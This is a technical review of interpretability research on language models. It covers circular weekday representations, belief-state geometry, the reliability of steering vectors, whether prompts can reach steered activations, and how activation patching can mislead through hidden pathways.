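A map of the combined measure for Llama has seven minima, one at each day. They extend inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel, hence the paper's title. The difference is large along the ring but small in other directions, and in GPT-2 XL it appears only along the ring.

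The seven English weekday words that the model could output explain part of the pattern, but not all of it. At the point of measurement, those words have only about 2% of the probability in the sentence templates, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions. When Gupta and colleagues removed them from the output, the pattern became much weaker but did not disappear, and the tokens that followed it most closely were not weekday words.

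The steps show that later layers tend to treat a state on an arc as one day or the other. But layer 2 itself could hold more than seven values, because later layers could turn a continuous quantity into a discrete one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a natural activation. The high sensitivity between days could also be specific to the spline, if the model's own path from Monday to Tuesday is different.

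### Looking for inputs that land between the days

If the arcs have a meaning, some inputs should produce activations on them. Gupta and colleagues looked for such inputs in three ways, all in Llama 3.1 8B.

#### Time of day

They first used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days. Late times moved the activation towards the next day and early times towards the previous one, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shift never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time evenly, with noon at each day's centroid, midnight would be 22 to 30 degrees from that centroid. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

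The model does represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the ring. When the researchers averaged the activations for each hour, 99.8% of the variation between those averages lay outside that plane.

To test whether the small shift along the ring affects the model's predictions, they used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the average hour the model predicted. Moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day changed that average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. On an evenly divided ring, the same movement would represent 12 hours. A change of the same size along the part of the late-minus-early difference that lies off the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its sign. So the shift that Engels and colleagues saw is real, but the model doesn't appear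 to use it to represent time.

#### Uncertainty between two days

A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent "Monday or Tuesday". Wurgaft and colleagues' results seem to support this, since their model splits its probability between the two days at that point. Gupta and colleagues tested the idea with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", whose wording ranged from favoring one day to favoring the other.

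As the sentence made the day less certain, the activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two days and moved towards the centre, not along the arc. At an even split between the two days, their distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence named one day with certainty. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay near that day's spoke and farther from the centre again.

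The researchers analysed the two groups separately because the centroid of the evenly split sentences would have fallen in the gap between the groups and hidden this.

The result is clearest for days two or three apart. Each arc connects neighbouring days, whose spokes are so close that the groups don't separate cleanly. Wurgaft and colleagues report a compatible result from Llama 3.1 70B. Asking it to add larger numbers of days made it less certain, and the weekday centroids formed rings arranged roughly like a cylinder. Moving around a ring changed the day, and moving between rings changed the model's uncertainty.

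#### Natural text

The third test used 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. At first, the arcs seemed full of activations. Across 32,799 excerpts, the activations for a single day were scattered by 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

To find out what caused the scatter, Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the final weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes any effect of the preceding text that is the same for all seven days. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. Most of the scatter had come from contexts that moved the whole ring, so an activation that seemed to lie between Monday and Tuesday was usually a Monday or a Tuesday on a shifted ring.

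This test can miss some meanings. In English, the time of day often follows the weekday, as in "Monday night", and if a model processes text from left to right, its activation at "Monday" can't reflect the word "night" that comes after it. Excerpts that end at the weekday therefore contain little of the information most likely to place an activation on an arc.

#### What the two sets of results support

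The two groups' main results are compatible. Wurgaft and colleagues found evidence that the days lie in order around a ring and that following the ring is useful near the output. Gupta and colleagues found evidence that the arcs between days don't represent a time of day or uncertainty between two days, and that steering early in the network mostly selects one of seven states. A researcher can therefore use the curve to move a model from Monday to Thursday without assuming that the model has a state for "Monday and a half".

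Gupta and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to other curves. They studied one concept, which was especially likely to look discrete because it has only seven values.

### Quantities that are themselves continuous

Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car drives up and down a valley. They divided the car's continuous range of positions into 100 bins and fitted a curve through the average activation in each. The data determine almost all of this curve, whereas the weekday spline had only seven knots. When the activation moved in a straight line between two positions, the network drew a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the activation followed the curve instead.

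#### Belief states

Probabilities are also continuous, and some networks represent them in a way that gives even a straight-line midpoint a clear meaning. Researchers study this with hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit tokens. An observer sees only the tokens, and the observer's *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. With three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a triangle, with certainty at the corners and uncertainty everywhere else.

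After a token x, the belief η changes to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting x. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B, and never switches between them. It emits x with probability 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B. An observer who starts with an even belief, (0.5, 0.5), expects x with probability 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. After seeing x, the observer's belief is (0.45, 0.15) / 0.6, or (0.75, 0.25). The even belief is the midpoint between certainty that the state is A and certainty that it is B. For any two beliefs about such a process, the midpoint belief gives the average of their predictions, because the prediction is a linear function of the belief.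 If a network stores beliefs linearly, the midpoint between two activations therefore represents the belief halfway between the two they represent.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found that small transformers store beliefs this way. They trained one on a process with three hidden states, for which the theory predicts that beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations formed the same fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre, so the method alone had not created the pattern.

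In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information that matters only for later tokens.

A midpoint between two of these beliefs may not belong to the fractal, so there may be no sequence of tokens that leads to it. It is still meaningful, because it is a valid probability distribution over the hidden states.

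#### Whether models use intermediate beliefs

Regression shows that beliefs are present in the activations, but not that later layers use them. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, tested whether they do in transformers trained on two interacting processes. They replaced the part of the activation that encodes the belief about one process with the belief from another sequence. This moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the one the new belief implies. When they wrote in a mixture of the old and new beliefs, the prediction was also intermediate. This is direct evidence that the network can use points between two beliefs, though the method did not steer every process effectively.

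Whether such an intervention works can also depend on how researchers locate the belief. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) moves beliefs in 20 small steps towards each of 496 targets spread evenly over the triangle and compares the output with the prediction each belief implies. It reports that unregularized probes, which are regressions with no penalty on large weights, tend to find directions that decode a belief well but don't control the output as they should.

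Large language models show similar behaviour on processes that they encounter only in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six models sequences of 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear regression recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then steered with

h̃ = h + emb(target belief) − emb(current belief)

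where emb is a fitted linear map from beliefs to activations. This has the same form as steering around the weekday ring, with a belief in place of a day. After they changed the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved to those implied by the target belief, and were often about as accurate for it as the unaltered models' predictions were for the original one. Writing in a random belief did not have this effect.

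The layer mattered here too, with interventions working best in the final third of the network. When interventions were made in earlier layers, later layers often restored the original prediction. Because next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, the interventions might have worked by changing only those probabilities. The experiments don't show whether the rest of the belief affects predictions of later tokens.

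#### Two ways to be between 300 and 700

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the straight path and the curved path lead to different beliefs. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. Activations for lists with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, formed a smooth curve.

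The researchers then tried to steer the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. When they moved along the straight line towards the centroid for 700, the mean reached 500 but the predictions were spread much too widely. Following a spline through the centroids kept the standard deviation close to 100.

The wide spread can be meaningful. An even mixture of the two original distributions also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is √(100² + 200²), or about 224. This mixture represents the belief of an observer who thinks the mean is either 300 or 700 but doesn't know which, while the midpoint of the curve represents the belief of one who is confident that the mean is 500. Both beliefs are intermediate. Sarfati and colleagues wanted the second, but a researcher with a different purpose might want the first.

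The model doesn't always stay on the curve either. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean moved quickly to the new value, but the predicted spread grew at first and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. So in an ordinary run, the model left the curve for a standard deviation of 100 and passed through states of greater uncertainty on its way from one mean to the other. Following the fitted curve gives the intended output, but it doesn't reproduce the path the model takes when the evidence changes.

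Sarfati and colleagues steered at the last layer, where smooth changes in the output are easiest to produce. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities to future work, so it is unclear whether steering at an early layer along the curve for the mean would change the output gradually or in steps.

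## Steering vectors and whether any prompt produces the states they create

Steering along the weekday ring moves an activation toward a definite target, such as the centroid for Thursday. Most steering has no such target. Researchers add one fixed vector to every activation, for example to make a model more cautious or less likely to refuse, and the result need not lie near any centroid. The vector may not represent the behaviour well, and it may create states that the model never reaches from text.

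### An average over differences that may disagree

The usual vector comes from pairs of prompts. One pair might offer a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, with the impatient answer filled in on one copy and the patient answer on the other. If a⁺ᵢ and a⁻ᵢ are the activations for the two copies of question i, their difference is

Δᵢ = a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ

and the steering vector is the average of these differences,

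v = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n = c₊ − c₋

The last step only reorders the sum, which is why researchers call v a difference of means. So v doesn't depend on how the answers are paired. If we matched each impatient answer with the patient answer to some other question, every Δᵢ would change but v would stay the same. We therefore can't tell from v alone whether the individual differences are similar.

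Suppose three quarters of the pairs differ by +2 along some direction and the rest by −2. The average is +1, and steering with it moves every activation by +1. For the quarter of the questions whose pairs differ by −2, this moves the activation towards the patient answer.

The differences can also vary in direction without harming steering. Suppose each difference is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 4, all perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity between each difference and the shared part is then only 3/5. But averaging over 250 pairs leaves the individual parts with a combined length of only about 0.25, so v is almost exactly the shared part. If later layers respond only to that part, steering works on every question.

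### Measures that predict unreliable steering

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines, among other things, how often steering backfires. The thesis covers 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's personality and attitudes. For each set, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. The score was the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer.

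Steering raised the average score but lowered the score on about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across question sets, and at 50% the vector is as likely to lower a question's score as to raise it.

Sets with a higher average cosine similarity between the Δᵢ and v had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. So did sets whose two groups of activations were better separated along v. Braun measured this separation with the discriminability index,

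d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

where the means and variances describe positions along the line through the two centroids. If the means are 2 apart, d′ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 when it is 2, with a large overlap.

In the sets that were hardest to steer, the groups overlapped along this line, but standard classifiers found other directions that separated them. That separation doesn't show that the model represents the behaviour clearly and that the difference of means misses it, because the classifiers had only 1,000 activations to separate in 4,096 dimensions. In a space that large, a plane can almost always separate any two groups of that size, even if the labels are random.

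Braun also tried to improve the vectors by adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, testing seven prompt formats in total. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format steered clearly better than the others. Some formats with instructions gave such consistent differences that ten pairs were enough to determine the vector's direction for most sets, but steering was no more reliable. The differences may have been consistent because similar instructions preceded all the questions, so every difference included the effect of those instructions. Consistency is therefore useful for comparing behaviours when the vectors come from the same format, but increasing it by changing the prompts may not improve steering.

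Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models and 38 datasets, which also covered truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as the slope of the average score against the steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Here Tr Σ is a group's total variance over all directions, so the ratio is high when the centroids are far apart relative to the scatter around them. The table shows how four measures correlate with steerability. Manifold capacity is higher when fewer random dimensions are enough to separate the groups, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy.

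| | Qwen 3 14B | Qwen 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Average cosine with v | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Across all models, the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.76, and it is 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. The rank correlation is 0.56 after controlling for the dataset.

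To find out what the ratio measures, the researchers made artificial activations by adding random amounts of unrelated features to a known direction v₀. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between v and v₀, but only −0.33 with the number of unrelated features active at once, and almost none with how much the features' directions overlapped. So in this setting, a low ratio means the average has missed the true direction. But the artificial data has one true direction by design, while a real behaviour may have several or none. Bhattarai and Alhanai also point out that their results are correlations, and that they measured the logits of fixed answers, not the quality of the text a steered model writes.

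All of these measures compare natural activations with one another, so a steering vector can score well on them and still produce an activation that no prompt produces.

### Why a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt

The proof that no prompt reaches a steered activation starts from the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely give different activations. Take two prompts, s and s′, and write the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights θ:

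h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts produce the same state when h is zero. Every operation in the network is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, w₁ − w₂ is zero only along a line in the plane of w₁ and w₂, and a random point in the plane has zero probability of lying on that line.

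It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which the two prompts give different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting, for instance by making one attention head copy an early token's information to the last position when the prompts differ only at that token. Because the number of pairs of prompts is finite, the sets of weights that cause collisions together still have zero volume.

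The probability of a collision stays zero after any finite number of training steps. Each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map that doesn't collapse any region of positive volume to zero volume, so it has zero probability of moving the weights onto one of these sets. The theorem requires the initial weights to be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and the MLP to use an activation function such as GELU, which lacks ReLU's sharp corner.

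Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the distance between a steered activation and a natural one,

g(θ) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r(s; θ) + v(θ))‖²

If v were random, we would expect the steered activation to miss every natural one. But a difference of means comes from the model's own activations and might be related to the gaps between them. The proof handles this by treating v as a function of the weights. Since v is a linear combination of finitely many activations, it is real-analytic too, and so is g. To complete the proof, Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the steered and natural activations differ, with separate constructions for prompts that differ in position, in the current token, or only in an earlier token. Their notation also allows for steering at earlier positions.

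The constructions require that each of the two sets of prompts used to build v has at least two prompts, that some prompt in one set differs in length from some prompt in the other, and that the prompts in a set don't all have the same token at any position. Mishra and colleagues consider these conditions realistic, but taken literally, the last one excludes many chat models, whose prompts all begin with the same special token. This is probably a gap in the proof and not a source of collisions, because a different choice of weights might work where theirs doesn't.

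A simpler argument gives nearly the same conclusion without such conditions. For two natural activations h and h′ and any nonzero steering vector v, whatever it represents, the equation h + λv = h′ holds for at most one strength λ. Only finitely many of the infinitely many possible strengths can therefore take h to a natural activation, because there are finitely many prompts.

An experimenter could also set v to the difference between two prompts' activations at one position, so that adding v to the first gives the second. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely ends at the next position. Adding v there too would preserve the match only if the two runs' activations again differed by v. A prompt could reproduce the whole steered run only if this coincidence occurred at every position.

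### Searching for the prompts behind steered activations

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that makes a model refuse less often and one that gives it a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each.

The main test used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position and keeps the one whose activation matches. It then repeats this at each later position, keeping the tokens already found. The work grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, whereas trying every possible prompt would be infeasible.

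SipIt recovered the original text from natural activations in all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt. When forced to continue with the nearest token at each position, it usually returned the original prompt, sometimes with small changes. Running the model on this reconstructed prompt gave the unsteered answer. The original tokens generally remained the nearest even at high steering strengths.

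The researchers take this as a sign that steering moves activations in an unnatural way that no other prompt can imitate. A less dramatic explanation is geometric. Suppose another token's activation is 10 away from the original, in a direction perpendicular to v. After steering by 20, the steered activation is 20 from the original and √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, from the other token's activation. The original stays nearest at any steering strength because v doesn't point towards the other token. A vector for a general trait such as caution should behave like this, since no single word stands for the trait.

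SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. To relax this assumption, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 demonstrations before the question, each pairing a similar question with a steered model's answer. If demonstrations worked like steering, the activations at the question should have moved towards the steered ones. In the Llama model, they were closest with no demonstrations and moved further away as more were added. In the other models, the distance increased only slightly.

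Total distance is a crude measure for this purpose because a long prompt changes an activation in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose steering moves an activation by 10 along v, and the demonstrations move it by 8 along v and by 12 in a perpendicular direction. The distance to the steered activation grows from 10 to √(2² + 12²), or 12.2, even though the demonstrations move the activation 80% as far along v as steering does. Measuring the movement along v separately would distinguish this case from one in which the demonstrations produce the behaviour without moving the activation along v.

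Another of their tests shows how little the output reveals about the internal state. When told to copy out an answer that steering had produced, the Llama model did so word for word, but its activations at those words still didn't match the steered ones.

### What exact unreachability leaves open

The theorem addresses whether a steered activation exactly equals one that a prompt produces, not how close the two are. Because even a negligible shift makes an activation unreachable, the theorem can't separate harmful steering from harmless steering. Steering that changes the model's behaviour has moved the activation out of the region where later layers respond as they did to the original. The steered activation may now be in a region that belongs to other prompts, and its distance from the nearest activation those prompts produce could be tiny or enormous. Mishra and colleagues leave the question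 of closeness to future work.

Counting prompts can't show whether any prompt produces a given steered activation. A model with 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. If its activations have 2,048 entries and we divide the range of each entry into 100 equal intervals, the space contains 100²⁰⁴⁸, or 10⁴⁰⁹⁶, cells. There are far more prompts than cells, so every cell could contain the activation of some prompt. Any activation we chose would then match a prompt's activation to within 1% of the range in every entry. But some cells surely contain the activations of many prompts while others contain none, and only experiments can show whether steered activations lie in the empty cells.

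#### Finite precision

Computers store most real numbers only approximately, and Mishra and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover the effects of quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to an entry of 1 gives 1 again. If a steering vector is that small relative to every entry of the activation, the steered activation is identical to the natural one, which a prompt does produce.

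Rounding also makes it less clear what it means for a prompt to produce a given activation. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares runs of TinyLlama-1.1B in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. The distance between the two versions of an activation grows from 0.002 at the start of the network to 0.92 at the last layer. A steering effect smaller than this would hardly count as a departure from what the prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues had a similar problem, because processing prompts in batches slightly changes the results. In their large searches, they accepted a token as a match if its distance was about ten times smaller than that of the next best token, so in practice they were testing for closeness.

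If each entry of a vector is stored in 16 bits, some different prompts must produce the same vector. An entry can take at most 65,536 values, so 2,048 entries allow about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ different vectors, but the model above has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 2,000 tokens. Such collisions seem very hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding one.

Coarser rounding makes prompts harder to tell apart. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) counts pairs of prompts whose activations at the last token nearly coincide in Llama-3.1-8B. At full precision, such pairs appear only in the early layers and only with the loosest tolerance, 0.01. At 4 bits per number, they appear throughout the network and become much more common in the last third of the layers. But prompts that come close to each other don't necessarily come close to steered activations,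 which still had no match when Mishra and colleagues repeated their tests on a 4-bit version of the Llama model.

### Steering and examples as two ways to change a belief

Steering and prompting can have very similar effects on behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain both as changes in how strongly a model believes that some concept applies, such as that it should answer as a narcissist would. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a concept c against its opposite c′, given a prompt x, are

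log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, the belief before any evidence, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. Examples add to the evidence. Steering changes the prior, because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. If the model represents the concept along a straight line, this shift is proportional to the steering strength m. With N examples in the prompt, the full equation is

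log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the original prior, a is the effect of steering, and γ and α describe how evidence builds up. Each further example counts for less than the one before if α is between 0 and 1.

If b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds without steering reach zero at 36 examples (√N = 6), where both answers are equally likely. A steering strength of 1 reduces this to 16 examples, and a strength of 2 reduces it to 4. When the log-odds are near zero, a small change in the steering strength or the number of examples can switch the model from one behaviour to the other.

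The researchers tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of questions about unusual personality traits and attitudes, using up to 128 examples. They fitted it to some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. The equation also predicted the number of examples needed to reach even odds, with a correlation of 0.97. A general bias towards "yes" can't explain this, because "no" matched the trait for half of the statements.

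The equation holds only over a limited range of steering strengths, up to about 3 for some traits and 1.5 for others. Beyond that range, more steering no longer steadily strengthens the behaviour, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the activations have left the region where the model represents the belief. Steering also tended to work in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

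Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction but deny that steering and examples are equivalent inside the model, because there may be no set of examples that produces the steered activations. Insofar as this objection rests on the theorem, its standard is too strict. Two prompts that contain the same examples in a different order also almost surely have different activations, but this doesn't mean they can't express the same belief. Bigelow and colleagues predict only the probability of an answer, which many different internal states can produce. The experiment with demonstrations is better evidence of a difference in mechanism, but it yielded only total distances.

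A more serious limit of the belief account is that it describes averages. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to the model's average behaviour, using the same steering effect a for every question. In Braun's results on the same kind of question, steering lowered the score for about a third of the questions. An equation with one positive value of a can fit the average and still be wrong about those questions.

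#### Whether text can come close

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for text that brings a model's activations as close as possible to the steered ones, testing two behaviours in small models. Text could reproduce almost all of the effect of steering a model to answer in German, but only part of the effect for the other behaviour. In both cases, the activations moved closer to the steered ones, but a gap remained.

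This is compatible with the theorem, but it shows that the theorem implies little about behaviour, because a text can have much the same effect as a steered activation without matching it exactly. How closely a text matches the activation doesn't reliably predict its effect either, since the remaining gaps were similar for the two behaviours but the text was more successful for one than the other. Whether a prompt can do what a steering vector does seems to depend on the behaviour, so researchers have to test each one.

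Even a successful search would show only that an activation is reachable, and strange text can produce states far from those of ordinary text.

### What a network does and what it can be made to do

Some interpretability researchers have a more general objection to using steering as evidence. They argue that a steering vector can show what a network is capable of after someone changes its state, but not how the network works now. They compare the network to a computer program in which some code runs and other code would run only if someone altered the memory. To explain the program's output, we need to know only about the code that ran. Mishra and colleagues similarly worry that conclusions about mechanisms may describe unusual internal states rather than anything the model computes from ordinary prompts.

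The usual reply is that steering can be useful even if no prompt could produce the resulting activations. A developer who wants a model to answer in German, for example, cares whether it does so fluently. Activations that ordinary text doesn't produce may even help in finding backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into a model to appear only after a secret trigger. A search limited to the activations of ordinary text could miss them.

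Suppose that adding a steering vector v makes a model refuse a harmless request. This is good evidence that the later layers can turn v into a refusal. They do so in ordinary use if natural activations vary along v in the same way and the model's refusals depend on that variation. A high d′ supports the first condition, and removing the natural variation along v while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged would test the second. Neither condition requires a prompt that produces the steered activation. Restricting steering to directions in which natural activations vary isn't enough to establish both conditions, because activations can vary along a direction that the model never uses.

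## How an intervention can give the right answer by the wrong route

Activation patching can produce exactly the output a researcher predicted through a computation that the model doesn't perform on ordinary text. The values it writes in come from a real run, which makes it look safer than steering, but researchers often replace only part of an activation. The result then combines values from two runs that may never occur together.

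Grant and colleagues give an example with four numbers. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the network's decision depends on the sign of y. On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ matter. Take the natural activations (1, 1, 1, 1), where y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1), where y = −1. If we copy only h₂ from the second into the first, we get (1, 3, 1, 1), and y = 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The decision flips, and y even takes the same value as in the second run. A researcher could easily conclude that h₂ carries the decision, although h₁ cancels its effect on every natural input.

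### Why partial patches leave the natural region

A patch between two activations of the same class can already leave the region that the class occupies. Suppose the class fills a disc with centre c and radius r, and take two of its points, c + u and c + v. If we copy the first coordinate from one and keep the second coordinate of the other, we get

ĥ = c + (u₁, v₂)

at a distance of √(u₁² + v₂²) from the centre. With u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original points lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched point is √(r² + r²), or 1.41r, from the centre.

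This is the worst case. If we pick both points at random from the disc, only about 9% of patched points land outside it. If the activations lie on a circle, as the weekday centroids roughly do, almost every patched point lands off the circle, half of them outside it and half inside.

Grant and colleagues also prove that such patches always stay inside a set only if the set contains every combination of its coordinate values. If the patches always stay inside, we can build any combination by starting from a point with the desired first value, copying in the second value from a point that has it, and so on. Each patched point is in the set, so the final combination is too.

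A convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Without convexity, a complete grid of separate points also qualifies, such as the four corners of an upright square. In both cases, any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others, so correlated features break the condition. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its own axes and could in principle find some along which the region is a box. But a disc looks the same from every angle, so no choice of axes makes it a box.

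### How far common methods diverge

To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues compared altered activations with natural ones for three methods. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they measured the distance between natural activations and other natural activations.

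For mean-difference patching, they studied how Llama 3 8B links people or things to their attributes, adding the difference between two centroids to its activations in 100 contexts with four token positions each. For sparse autoencoders, they replaced 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions. For DAS, they took 1,000 altered activations from an earlier experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. That experiment used a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap.

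All three methods gave distances above the baseline. For mean-difference patching, a plot of the two main directions of variation showed the divergence even at the layer where the distance was smallest. Both mean-difference patching and DAS can diverge even when they change the model's answers as intended. Some distance is unsurprising for a sparse autoencoder, which never reconstructs an activation perfectly. A total distance over thousands of dimensions also doesn't show whether later layers respond to the difference, and Grant and colleagues don't think their measurements invalidate the methods.

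### Harmless divergence

Grant and colleagues extend the idea of a null-space from a single weight matrix to any later computation ψ, which can include all the remaining layers. Its behavioural null-space, for a set X of activations, contains every change v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

They call divergence of this kind harmless for claims about ψ as a whole.

Suppose a network stores two numbers, a and b, and later layers use the value of a but only the sign of b. On natural inputs, both are 1 or both are 5. Copying b from a run where both are 1 into a run where both are 5 gives (5, 1), which no natural input produces, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same. A researcher who concludes that only the sign of b matters is right, even though the evidence comes from an unnatural state.

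The same change can undermine a claim about what happens inside ψ. If a change raises the activations of two units whose effects later cancel, the output stays the same, but a researcher will be misled about what those units normally do. Sometimes researchers have to create divergence on purpose, because the only direct way to show that a direction has no effect is to push activations along it.

### Pernicious divergence in a small network

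Divergence is pernicious when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which this happens. It has four inputs and three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The centroid of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and that of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean difference is

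δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

Adding δ to the class B states should turn them into class A.

| State | Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
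| Centroid of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both altered states get a positive score, so the intervention succeeds both times. But B₁ + δ succeeds only through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. B₂ + δ gives unit 1 the same value as A₁ does, 0.25, but by a different route. The first two inputs only bring unit 1 up to its threshold, and the entire 0.25 comes from the fourth input, which is left over from class B and is zero in every natural state of class A.

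The centroid of class A scores 0, the same as class B. The network recognizes class A through either unit 1 or unit 2, and the average of the two states is too weak to activate either unit. The centroid is the only point on the line between A₁ and A₂ where neither unit is active, since unit 1 is active everywhere on one side of it and unit 2 everywhere on the other.

Grant and colleagues test the example by moving the altered states to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A. They find that the network no longer assigns the states to class A, and conclude that divergence had caused the original success. But the hull here is the line between A₁ and A₂, and the nearest point to both altered states is the centroid, the only point on the line that the network doesn't assign to class A. The test would therefore give the same result whatever had caused the original success. The activity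 of unit 3 is better evidence of a hidden pathway.

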